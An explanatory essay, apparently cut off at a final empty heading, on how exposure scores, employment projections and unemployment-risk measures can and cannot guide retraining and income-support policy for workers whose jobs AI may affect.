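# Using Forecasts of Job Loss to Guide Labour-Market Policy

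## What is forecast, and what labour-market policy can do with it

Forecasts of job loss estimate how many jobs will disappear, in which occupations and places, and which workers will then have trouble finding another job. Governments use them to decide whom to retrain, whom to help with a job search and when to extend income support. Statistical agencies have projected employment by occupation for decades, and employment agencies in a number of countries score newly registered jobseekers by their chance of staying out of work. Newer measures rate occupations by how much of their work artificial intelligence (AI) could do. AI has also cast doubt on the older methods' assumption that the next ten years will be much like the last.

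Suppose a regional employment agency has money for 800 training places, and its region has 4,000 clerical workers (office clerks, receptionists, payroll staff) whose employers are buying AI software. Like real agencies, it can train people now, while they still have jobs, or save the money for those who turn out to need it.

Clerical workers are the obvious example. In *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed several different ways of measuring exposure to AI and found office and administrative support prominent under most of them. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) counted 6.1 million American workers in occupations where exposure is high and workers are poorly placed to cope with losing a job, because they have small savings, have narrow skills, live where there are few openings,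 or are older. Most of the 6.1 million are in clerical and administrative jobs, and 86% are women.

Sources disagree on whether AI is already putting such people out of work. The European Training Foundation's *The impact of AI on labour markets* (2026), a literature review completed in December 2025, found that AI had so far had almost no effect on total employment, and left the eventual effect open. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported official figures for 18 occupations that US government statisticians had flagged as exposed to AI. Employment in them fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8%. Both findings can be right, because a small loss among ten million jobs barely changes total national employment, and a firm may want fewer secretaries for reasons unrelated to AI.

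### Losing a job and being unemployed

Job displacement is the involuntary loss of a job because the work, the position or the employer has gone. A clerk who resigns for a better job is not displaced, nor is one dismissed for poor work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a similar definition in its *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). It counts people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, they had too little work to do, or their employer abolished their position or shift. By that definition, 7.4 million Americans were displaced between 2023 and 2025, of whom 3.3 million had held the job for at least three years.

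Unemployment, by contrast, is a state that a person is in at a given moment. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and, usually, have looked for it in the past four weeks. In February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation* (2026), 6.0 million Americans wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed because they had not been looking or could not have started. Unemployment is called long-term when it lasts beyond a set period, usually twelve months, though American statistics use 27 weeks.

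A worker can lose her job to a machine and never be counted as unemployed, because she may find other work before anyone surveys her, stop looking, or retire. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 66.1% of the 3.3 million long-tenured displaced workers had a job again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force. Fewer than one in five of them were therefore counted as unemployed that month. Among those who moved from one full-time job to another and reported their earlier pay, about 49% were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the survey two years earlier.

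The number of clerks who will lose their jobs is therefore very different from the number who will be unemployed. The agency most wants to find the people who will lose a job and not recover, and they are a minority of the displaced.

### Five kinds of prediction

People call all sorts of numbers forecasts of job loss. Most of them are not forecasts, and some are not about job loss.

An exposure score measures how far AI could do, or has been observed doing, the tasks of an occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own ratings in August 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* states that a category is not a forecast of employment, a probability that employers will adopt AI or an estimate of how many workers AI will replace. The categories are also purely relative, so "very high" means high compared with other occupations. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026),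 in *AI Exposure Scores*, call such scores signals rather than forecasts, and object that policy analysts keep using them to decide which workers need protection, a question the scores were not designed to answer. The scores also cannot help a regional employment agency choose among office clerks, because every clerk in the region has the same score.

An employment projection is an estimate of future jobs by industry and occupation that holds only under stated assumptions. In the latest American projections, published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2026), office and administrative support loses 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, a fall of 4.0% and the largest of any major occupational group. The release describes the projections as "not intended to be a forecast". They assume full employment in the final year, so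 they leave out much of the unemployment that employment agencies exist to address. They also assume that technology advances at its historical pace. The statisticians write that their methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if it advances much faster.

Even a correct projection of employment in an occupation doesn't show who will lose their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that the number of general office clerks will fall from 2.60 million to 2.44 million over the decade. At about 0.6% a year, the decline is slow enough that employers could in principle manage it without layoffs, by not replacing people who retire or move on. But sudden closures in a few towns could also produce the same national figure.

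A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that a specified event will happen by a specified date. An invented example is a 20% chance that clerical employment in the region will be at least a tenth lower by the end of 2028. The advantage of such forecasts is that a forecaster's record can be checked. No single outcome refutes a 20% forecast, but if a forecaster makes a hundred of them on separate matters and sixty of the events happen, the forecaster's probabilities were too low. A projection is much harder to test because it has no probability attached and its makers can attribute a miss to unmet assumptions.

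Indicators such as the unemployment rate, new benefit claims and layoff notices measure the present, and become predictions only when someone assumes that the trend will continue. They can also seem to conflict with the projections. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that unemployment among American office and administrative support workers was 4.0% in June 2026, up from 3.6% a year earlier but still below the rate for the whole workforce. Yet government economists expect the occupation's long decline to continue. Low unemployment is consistent with that decline, because an occupation can shrink for years while the people leaving it retire or find other work.

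Last, an individual risk score estimates the chance that a particular jobseeker will remain unemployed past a given date. Employment agencies call this profiling. It normally starts after a person registers as unemployed, so it can't help identify which of the 4,000 clerks will lose their jobs. A high score is also not evidence that a training course would help that person.

| Kind of prediction | What it estimates | Decision it can inform | What it leaves open |
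|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | Overlap between AI and an occupation's tasks | Which occupations to study or watch | Whether and when jobs go |
| Employment projection | Jobs by occupation in ten years, under assumptions | Which courses to fund and expand | Who loses a job, and where |
| Probabilistic forecast | Chance of a defined event by a date | How much to prepare for a rare but large loss | Which people to help |
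| Indicator of the present | Job loss or unemployment now | When to send staff or extend benefits | Whether the trend will last |
| Individual risk score | One jobseeker's chance of staying unemployed | Whom to see first, and how often | Which programme would help |

Results from one of these tools can inform the use of another. *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics staff poster, describes how the projections team used published exposure scores to choose which occupations to investigate. The team made conservative adjustments to the projections, and only after separate research on each occupation. This modest use of exposure scores is probably the right one.

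### What the decisions need

The measures a government can take fall into three groups, and they differ mainly in how early somebody has to commit.

Active labour-market policy covers public programmes that help people into work, such as job-search help, hiring subsidies and training. A legislature or ministry sets the budget, but a caseworker in the public employment service (the agency that registers jobseekers and assigns programmes) usually decides what help each person gets. Job-search help needs little lead time (the interval between a warning and the job loss it concerns). A caseworker can start within days of a layoff notice, or on the day the person registers, and can change the plan two weeks later if it isn't working.

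Retraining formally belongs to the same group of policies, but it takes longer. National or state governments fund it, regional boards and colleges decide which occupations to teach for, and a caseworker or the worker decides who enrols. A college may need a year to design a course and hire teachers, and students then need months or years to finish it. If all this begins only when workers are dismissed, they go without a wage in the meantime. Retraining therefore needs the longest warning of any of these policies. A false warning also wastes the most here, because a clerk may give up a year to prepare for a job loss that never comes. Official use of ten-year projections is mainly for planning retraining. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American policymakers widely rely on state and national projections when they make decisions about education and training, how to allocate funds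 and which programmes to offer.

Social protection is income support for people without work or earnings, chiefly unemployment insurance. Legislatures set the rules for a whole nation or state. Payments begin after the loss, so nobody has to predict who will need them. But passing laws, securing money and setting up computer systems take time. A government can avoid some forecasting by legislating in advance for a response that starts when an indicator crosses a threshold. Lund and colleagues argue that policy built on scenarios and triggers withstands forecasting error better than policy tied to a single forecast. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, from the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), similarly recommends exploring an adjustment programme that would grow with the measured impact on workers. Brookings, in *Getting to all-of-the-above*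 (2026), makes a similar distinction between training that is open to everyone at all times and contingent help, such as income replacement or aid to hard-hit industries and regions.

Aid limited to one cause of job loss is also hard to administer, because an official has to establish why each job was lost. The United States has repeatedly tried such aid, for coal miners and loggers affected by environmental rules and for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) examines the trade case for its bearing on AI. Establishing the cause is already hard with imports and is likely to be harder with AI. Brookings notes that researchers have trouble separating AI's effect from other changes in the economy, and a county office looking at one insurance firm's redundancies is unlikely to do better.

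Millner and Heyen (2017) modelled the value of prediction at different lead times and asked whether short-run forecasts can replace long-run ones when a decision-maker can adjust as news arrives. In labour-market policy, how far ahead forecasts need to extend must depend largely on how hard it is to change course. Job-search help is easy to adjust, so reliable data on the previous month are enough. A college that has hired instructors for a three-year programme cannot adjust as easily, so it needs longer-range forecasts.

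### When a forecast is worth having

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It can match what the forecaster really believes (consistency), match what then happens (quality), or leave its users better off (value). A forecast can have the first two without the third. Murphy wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and that they gain value by influencing what users decide (quoted in Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*).

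A forecast of job loss has value if it arrives in time to act on, it changes a decision, and the new decision works better than the one it replaces. Accuracy helps a forecast meet these conditions but does not guarantee that it will meet any of them.

Advance notice of layoffs is a useful case because a written notice is about as accurate as a warning can be. About 45% of the long-tenured workers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey received one. Their re-employment rates were not statistically different from those of workers without notice, whether the cause was a closure, an abolished position or a lack of work. This comparison doesn't support the idea that warning people is enough by itself, but it is limited evidence. The survey measured employment in January 2026, up to three years after the job loss, so it could easily have missed workers with notice finding jobs sooner. Firms that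 give notice may also differ from those that don't.

The agency's own problem can be put in numbers, all of them invented. Of the 4,000 clerks, 600 (15%) will lose their jobs within two years. If the agency hands out its 800 places first come, first served, about 120 will go to people who are going to need them. Now it buys a forecast that flags 800 workers, of whom 240 (30%) will in fact lose their jobs. The other 560 are false positives, people flagged who would have been fine, and 360 of the 600 are false negatives, whom the forecast missed. Suppose too that the course raises a displaced worker's chance of being in work a year later by 10 percentage points, and does nothing for those who keep their jobs. This difference, between taking part and not taking part, is the treatment effect. The gain from the forecast is then

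places × (share of real cases with the forecast − share without it) × treatment effect
= 800 × (0.30 − 0.15) × 0.10 = 12 people.

A forecast twice as good as chance has put twelve more people in work. Doubling the treatment effect would raise that to 24, and so would a forecast good enough that 45% of the flagged workers go on to lose their jobs. The agency might well find it easier to improve the course. If the course takes nine months and the warning comes three months ahead, much of the gain may be lost, because people lose their jobs before they finish. The result also depends heavily on what the agency would have done otherwise. Experienced caseworkers who know the local employers might, without any model, have chosen a group in which 28% went on to lose their jobs. Compared with that choice, the same forecast puts fewer than two more people in work, and that is before subtracting its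 cost.

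## How occupations are scored for exposure to AI

An exposure score is the easiest warning for an employment agency to get, since researchers publish scores for nearly every occupation and the agency needs no data of its own. Many of these scores derive from one study. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of each American occupation's work would go faster with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Lund and colleagues object to using that study's scores in policy.

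### From a list of tasks to a score

Exposure scores are based on O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks occupations down into tasks. Each task is a short statement, such as "Cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons" for casino cashiers. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used has 1,016 occupations, 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader activities that recur across occupations.

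For each task or activity, a rater judged whether an LLM would cut the time a person needs by at least half at equal quality, meaning that whoever received the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. If the LLM alone would save that much time, the task was rated directly exposed. If the saving would require extra software built around the LLM, the task was rated exposed with software. All other tasks were rated unexposed. The researchers admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They set it high partly because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the raters' estimates. Raters had to imagine an early LLM that could take in up to 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts.

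The raters were the researchers, contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models, and GPT-4. The human raters mostly scored the broader activities, usually without knowing which occupations those activities belonged to. This caused some odd results, because an activity such as "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier handing over banknotes and an online merchant emailing a receipt.

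People and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks when the question was only whether a task was directly exposed. That is not much higher than the roughly 75% expected by chance, given that each put about 15% of tasks in that group. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. It rose to 0.59 when tasks exposed with software counted for half, and agreement was much closer once the ratings were averaged across the tasks of each occupation.

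Eloundou and colleagues average across an occupation's tasks to calculate three exposure scores, which differ only in how much they count tasks that are exposed with software. The table shows the scores for an invented occupation with ten tasks, of which three are directly exposed, four are exposed with software and three are unexposed. It also gives the human raters' results for real occupations.

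| Score | Calculation for the invented occupation | Result | Average real occupation | Real occupations with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: direct exposure only | 3 ÷ 10 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 2.3% |
| Middle: software tasks count half | (3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 21.6% |
| Broad: software tasks count in full | (3 + 4) ÷ 10 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 47.3% |

The share of occupations that look heavily exposed ranges from one in forty to nearly half, depending on how one treats software that mostly did not exist in 2023. Most later work uses the middle score.

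In practice, the researchers give a task that O\*NET marks as core to the occupation twice the weight of a supplemental one. If the three directly exposed tasks in the example were supplemental and the other seven core, the strict score would drop from 0.3 to 3 ÷ 17, or 0.18. The weights don't account for time, so a core task that takes ten minutes a month counts as much as one that fills every morning, and barbers score as fairly exposed. The score also doesn't separate tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one, as Eloundou and colleagues state in their definition.

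### Why 47% became 9%

Well before LLMs, researchers disagreed about how to score jobs for automation. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, trained a statistical classifier on those labels, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They classed workers as high risk if their occupation's probability was above 70%.

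The classifier sometimes contradicted the labels it had learned from. Frey and Osborne had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation, as the American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* notes. The Forum also objects to how Frey and Osborne chose the 70 occupations. They picked those whose labels they felt sure of, thinking this would reduce bias, but people who agree can all make the same mistake.

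Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that only 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries. The share was 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria, so including other countries can't explain much of the gap between this estimate and Frey and Osborne's. The estimates differ mainly because Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage scored the tasks of individual workers, which vary among people with the same job title. Occupations that Frey and Osborne labelled high-risk often contain many tasks that are hard to automate.

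Suppose that bookkeeping has a 90% probability of automation and a region has 1,000 bookkeepers. Scoring the occupation as a whole puts all 1,000 at high risk. If a survey finds that 800 of them spend much of the week advising clients or chasing late payers, their individual probabilities may fall below the 70% threshold for high risk, which would reduce the count to 200 without any change in the technology. The 47% and the 9% are both estimates of what machines could do, not forecasts of how many people will lose their jobs.

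The newer LLM scores are built from tasks, but they don't fully answer this objection because everyone in an occupation still gets the same score.

### Scores built from observed use

AI companies can also see how people use their products. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) uses records from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build a score called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if it is feasible with an LLM according to Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and people use Claude for it at work often enough. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works with Claude gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

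An LLM could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered only 33%. Data entry clerks were among the most exposed, at 67%. About 30% of workers scored zero because their tasks hardly appeared in the usage records. Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude authorise drug refills, for example, although an LLM could speed up that task. Legal constraints, software requirements and the need for a person to check the work can limit use.

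Microsoft researchers took a different route with its Copilot chatbot. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 American conversations from January to September 2024. They had an LLM match each conversation to any of 332 work activities, and then scored each occupation by adding up, over its activities,

An activity counts towards an occupation's exposure score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of AI use. Its contribution is its completion rate, multiplied by the share of conversations where the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity and by the activity's weight in the occupation.

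If an activity makes up a fifth of an occupation, Copilot completes it 80% of the time, and its help is broad enough in half of the conversations, the activity adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 to the occupation's score. An activity that people rarely use Copilot for adds nothing. The researchers calculate the score once for what users were trying to do and once for what the AI did, then average the two. The distinction is useful because a user who asks how to fix a boiler is doing repair work, while the AI is only explaining.

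The Copilot scores correlate at 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, which is some evidence that the 2023 raters ranked occupations roughly correctly. But matching conversations to activities is imprecise. Two people doing it agreed only moderately (0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and people and the LLM agreed less, at 0.40.

A bigger problem is that chatbot users are not a representative sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) calculated in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations have 3.4% of American jobs but generate 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those from businesses. Food preparation workers have 8.8% of the jobs and 0.7% of the conversations. A score built on these records therefore mixes how useful AI is to an occupation with how many of its workers are customers, and more data from the same customers won't separate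 the two.

Yin and Ogut tested the scores on a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund. When they allocated the money by a ranking based on platform use, 39% went to occupations that were not flagged after they reweighted the ranking to match the workforce. They also worry about overlooking exposed occupations. An occupation can look unexposed because its workers have little access to AI, or because some have already lost their jobs and no longer show up in the data. If an insurer replaces its filing clerks with another company's software, the change won't appear in Claude's records.

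Observed scores are also less independent of theoretical scores than they seem. The Claude score directly incorporates ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, points out that a score built partly from theoretical exposure can't serve as independent evidence that workers have adopted AI.

### The official American categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five sources for its August 2026 categories rather than choosing one method. Two are the Claude and Copilot scores. The other three are theoretical: the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, a version in which Eisfeldt and colleagues had the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the same rubric, and an earlier dataset by Felten, Raj and Seamans. For that dataset, they asked survey respondents in 2020 whether ten uses of AI, none of them a present-day chatbot, were related to the abilities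 that jobs require.

The five scores use different scales, so the Bureau replaced each with a percentile rank, the share of occupations in the same source with a strictly lower score. A rank of 0.88 means that 88% of occupations scored lower. Eloundou and colleagues publish six scores, because people and GPT-4 each scored occupations on a strict, a middle and a broad measure. The Bureau ranked occupations on each of the six and took the median rank.

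Some sources don't cover every occupation. Of the 4,155 possible ranks (831 occupations in five sources), 211 were missing, affecting 75 occupations. The Bureau filled each gap with a rank predicted from the occupation's other ranks and its broad occupational group.

It then took two medians for each occupation, one over the three theoretical ranks and one over the two observed ranks. In an invented example, payroll clerks have theoretical ranks of 0.70, 0.88 and 0.91, so their theoretical median is 0.88. Their observed ranks are 0.60 and 0.80, so their observed median is the average of the two, 0.70. A clustering algorithm, which groups items that lie close together, then used each occupation's two medians to sort the occupations into low, moderate, high and very high categories.

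One extreme score can't move a median of three far, but the observed side uses an average, which an odd figure from either company would shift. The five sources are also not fully independent. Three of them depend on the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, so if the rubric is wrong about an occupation, all three may well be wrong. Three of the five come wholly or partly from companies that sell AI (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft). That doesn't make them wrong, but a government would want more independent measurement.

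The Bureau warns that its categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or productivity, and that "Low" does not mean an occupation is safe. It also notes that the categories do not distinguish between AI that automates work and AI that helps workers do it, and that the usage data do not show whether anyone in a given occupation used AI on the job. Most of the sources cover only language, not images or video, and the theoretical ones assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier.

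### What happens when the rater changes

The 2023 scores can be updated by giving the old rubric to a newer model, but the results depend heavily on which model is used. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 on identical tasks. The average exposure of an occupation ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, and two models gave the same rating to as few as 57% of the tasks.

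According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one AI model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51%. The models' rankings of occupations also barely correlated, so a policymaker could not rely on the order of occupations instead. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, for example, while Gemini ranked them much lower. In the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 scored economists as 10% exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50% and Claude as 80%.

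The original study showed signs of this. When Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4 two differently worded versions of their rubric, it gave matching middle scores for only 76% of tasks. Yin and colleagues see a deeper fault in using the technology under study as the measuring instrument. A newer model might give a higher score because it is more capable or only because it rates its own abilities differently, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone. They recommend that anyone using such scores report results from several models.

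Scores produced by models are not always this unstable. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a rubric built around the kinds of work that AI can learn by trial and error. Scores from its three models correlated at about 0.97 for occupations, and their averages were also close, between 29 and 33 on the index. Much of the instability therefore probably comes from the 2023 rubric, which requires raters to imagine software that nobody has written and guess how much time it would save. Agreement among models is still weaker evidence than a check against real work, since the models may make the same mistakes about what an accountant does.

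Lund and colleagues note that the models in the Yin study disagreed most about supervisory jobs and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Results were more stable for purely physical and purely linguistic occupations. An agency can therefore put more trust in a score for data entry clerks than in one for office supervisors.

### Old models, American tasks and separate pieces

Even stable scores become outdated. On one index of AI capability that Lund and colleagues use, the leading models had advanced by about 26% since the 2023 ratings. The percentage itself means little because the index has no natural unit, but a rating made for a model that could read 2,000 words plainly doesn't show the limits of today's systems. The error also varies by occupation, so old scores may misrank occupations as well as misstate their level of exposure.

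O\*NET describes American jobs, but researchers in other countries often use it. They have to match American occupations to their own country's classification, and the matches are loose. A study of Denmark left out occupations without a clean equivalent. O\*NET also has no category for the data workers, many of them in poorer countries, who label the material that AI systems learn from. One alternative is to ask local workers. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) combines LLM ratings with British survey answers about which tasks matter in people's own jobs. Two people in the same occupation can therefore get different scores, which partly answers the objection of Arntz and colleagues.

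Exposure scores also assume that a job is a set of separate tasks. Eloundou and colleagues conceded that if this is a poor description of how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund and colleagues review a model by Demirer and colleagues (2026) in which the order of tasks matters. Suppose a clerk opens an invoice, checks it, enters it, matches it to an order and approves payment. If AI can do the middle three steps, it can run them in one go, and the clerk only starts and finishes the job. If it can do the first, third and fifth steps, the work passes back and forth, and the saving may not be worth the trouble. The exposure score would be 0.6 in both cases, because three of the five tasks are exposed. Employers may also regroup the remaining steps into new jobs, which no one can predict from a list of existing tasks.

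### Adding demand and place

If AI makes an occupation's work much cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employers need as many workers as before, or more. OpenAI's jobs transition framework is meant to account for this. *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026) adapts an American version of the framework and sorts European occupations as follows.

Occupations with less than 50% exposure go into a group called "less immediate change". For the others, Richmond estimates how a 10% rise in productivity on the exposed tasks would change employment. The estimate is the sum of a direct effect, which is the fall in workers needed for the same output, and a scale effect, which is the rise in workers needed because people buy more. If the sum is positive, the occupation "may grow with AI". If it is not, the occupation is expected to "reorganise" when the loss is no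 more than 0.5%, or when the law, physical work or a personal relationship requires a human. The remaining occupations have "higher automation potential".

By this method, 14% of EU employment has higher automation potential, 27% will reorganise, 12% may grow and 47% faces less immediate change. The American shares, in the same order, were 18%, 24%, 12% and 46%. Customer service representatives are in the group with higher automation potential, but travel agents are not because, by Richmond's estimates, lower prices would bring in many new customers.

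The result can depend on the guess about demand. For example, a hypothetical occupation with a direct effect of −4% and a scale effect of +3% has a net effect of −1%, and it has higher automation potential if nothing requires a person. With a scale effect of +5%, the same occupation may grow. Richmond did not observe these effects but used a model to estimate them from job descriptions and structured assumptions. Richmond lists the exact prompts among the things needed to reproduce the estimates, so the concern about changing the rater applies here too. Richmond calls the results a map for preparation, not a forecast, and did not check the European version against Europeans' actual use of AI.

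The European estimates cover 2,609 occupations, but the data behind them are also less detailed than that number implies. Of the 4,210 links between American and European occupations, only 498 are exact matches. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, supplied employment figures only for broad groups of occupations, and Richmond divided each group among detailed occupations in the same proportions for every member state. A test with detailed Finnish figures changed no category's share by more than 0.85 percentage points, so the approximation may be good enough for national totals. But the difference between Germany, where 17% of employment has higher automation potential, and Estonia, where 10% does, comes from the countries' mix of broad occupations and can't be used to compare German and Estonian employers.

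Regional planners need to know where the exposed work is. The Iceberg Index, which Chopra and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their partners released in 2025, simulates 151 million American workers, each with an occupation, a location and a set of skills. It measures the wage value of the skills that AI systems can perform. In computing and technology, where AI use was already easy to see, the value of these skills came to 2.2% of American wages. Across administrative, financial and professional work, it came to 11.7% and was spread over every state.

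Tennessee cited the index in its AI workforce plan in November 2025. North Carolina and Utah also worked with the researchers, checking the model against their own labour data and starting to build policy scenarios with it. A state can use these scenarios to see which counties would be affected if employers adopted AI quickly, and to compare responses before paying for any of them. But the index measures technical exposure, and its makers do not present it as a prediction of job losses or of when employers will adopt AI. A county may have a high score even though no employer there is buying AI software.

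## Whether exposure scores predict job loss

Exposure scores would be a useful warning if workers in high-scoring occupations went on to lose their jobs more often than other workers. Testing this requires records of job loss by occupation, but until recently researchers mostly relied on employment and wage figures, which can hide job losses. If a firm dismisses 50 bookkeepers who can't use its new software and hires 60 who can, employment of bookkeepers rises by ten even though 50 have lost their jobs.

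### Measuring unemployment risk

Unemployment risk is the estimated probability that a worker in a given occupation, place and month is claiming unemployment benefit. American states record the last occupation of people who claim, so a researcher can divide the claimants from an occupation by everyone in it, whether working or claiming. Bayes' theorem, a rule for turning one conditional probability into another, gives the same answer from three shares:

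unemployment risk = (occupation's share of claimants × share of the labour force that is claiming) ÷ occupation's share of the labour force

In an invented region with a labour force of 100,000, 4% (4,000 people) are claiming benefit. Clerical workers are 15% of the claimants (600 people) and 10% of the labour force (10,000 people). Their unemployment risk is 0.15 × 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 0.06, or 6%, the same as 600 ÷ 10,000. This is one and a half times the average risk of 4%, because clerical workers' share of claimants is one and a half times their share of the labour force.

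The last share has to be of the whole labour force, which includes the claimants, not just people in work. Clerical workers are only 9.8% of people in work in this region, and using that figure would give 6.1%. The error is small here but grows in a slump, when many of an occupation's members are out of work.

The measure misses anyone who loses a job and does not claim benefits, including people who quickly take a worse job. It also misses most people looking for a first job, because they have no previous employer and usually can't claim. In the American records, claimants are sorted into only 22 broad groups, so payroll clerks, receptionists and dispatchers all count as office and administrative support. An agency can't use these records to check whether a score ranks payroll clerks and receptionists in the right order.

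### What a decade of claims showed

In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) calculated unemployment risk for each state, month and occupational group from 2010 to 2020. They found that employment was a poor guide to this risk, with a correlation of only −0.13 between an occupation's share of employment and its unemployment risk across all states and groups. In Nebraska, employment and unemployment risk in computing and mathematical jobs rose together, with a correlation of 0.86.

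They then tested a dozen published scores, including those of Frey and Osborne, Arntz and colleagues, and Eloundou and colleagues, along with the share of each occupation's workers who have a degree. The scores were only weakly related. On average, one score explained 11% of the variation in another. They combined the scores using LASSO regression, which weights each score and can drop one by setting its weight to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in unemployment risk each model explained.

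| What the model uses | Variation in unemployment risk explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's score alone | 0.1% |
| Arntz and colleagues' score alone (the best single score) | 10.7% |
| All the scores together | 29.8% |
| Skills, education, state, year and month, without the scores | 57.4% |
| All of these together | 75.5% |

The scores explain 29.8% of the variation on their own, but add only 18.1 percentage points to a model that already includes skills, education, place and season, since those factors already explain the other 11.7 points. Frank, Ahn and Moro take this addition as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but acknowledge that their study does not establish cause.

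That reading overstates what the scores can explain. Each score gives an occupation one fixed rating for the whole decade, so it can help explain why builders claim benefit more often than teachers year after year, but it can't by itself explain why claims from any one occupation rise. The score for exposure to LLMs describes a technology that hardly any employer could have used between 2010 and 2020, so any link between that score and unemployment in those years isn't the result of LLMs replacing workers. Its weight is also negative, so the model predicts less unemployment in occupations more exposed to LLMs, other things equal. Frey and Osborne's score has a negative weight in the full model too. Weights on overlapping scores are hard to interpret one at a time, but a ministry couldn't use this model to argue that higher exposure means higher risk.

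The study also did not test a forecast. The researchers checked their model on observations they had not used to fit it, and the scores still improved the predictions. This guards against a model that fits only the data it was built on, but the held-back observations came from the same decade as the rest. The model also includes an adjustment for each year, and a planner in 2016 could not have known the adjustment for 2017. The relationships changed over time too, so a planner who relied on the 2016 relationship between computer use and unemployment risk would have been wrong about 2020. The score for computer use became a stronger predictor of risk until 2016 and then a weaker one, and by 2020 higher computer use went with lower risk, perhaps because people who worked on computers could work from home in the pandemic.

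A fair test would fix the scores and weights at the end of one year, predict which occupations will see unemployment risk rise over the next two years, and compare those predictions with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's risk will continue. The test would predict the rise in risk because the level alone can mislead. Unemployment risk is highest in farming and construction, where much of the work is seasonal and money for AI retraining would be badly spent.

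### What happened to the jobs once rated high-risk

Enough time has passed to compare older exposure scores with later changes in employment. According to Frank, Ahn and Moro, analyses by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no significant fall in employment for occupations that such scores rated as highly exposed.

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) made a similar check for 2019 to 2024 in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They started with the 80 occupations at the top and bottom of the Microsoft Copilot scores and matched 70 of them to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and both groups did worse than the low-risk one. So the probabilities separated low-risk occupations from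 the rest but put the other two groups in the wrong order.

Even the wrong order of the risk groups may not mean much, because the 3% fall is a simple average of 36 occupations. It gives fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131%, the same weight as forklift drivers. Without fashion models, the average fall is about 6%, the same as for the moderate-risk group. Some individual predictions look very good. The number of telemarketers fell by 51% and the number of switchboard operators by 47%. But the number of roofers' helpers fell by 42%, though AI chatbots can do almost none of their work.

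The Copilot scores were a worse guide to job loss. Total employment rose by 4% in the occupations where Copilot was most applicable and fell by about 1% in those where it was least applicable. But only the last two of these five years came after ChatGPT's release, and the pandemic had hit manual jobs harder than office jobs. Frey and Osborne also gave no date by which the jobs would go, so five years of figures can't refute their prediction, and planners can't do much with it.

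### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

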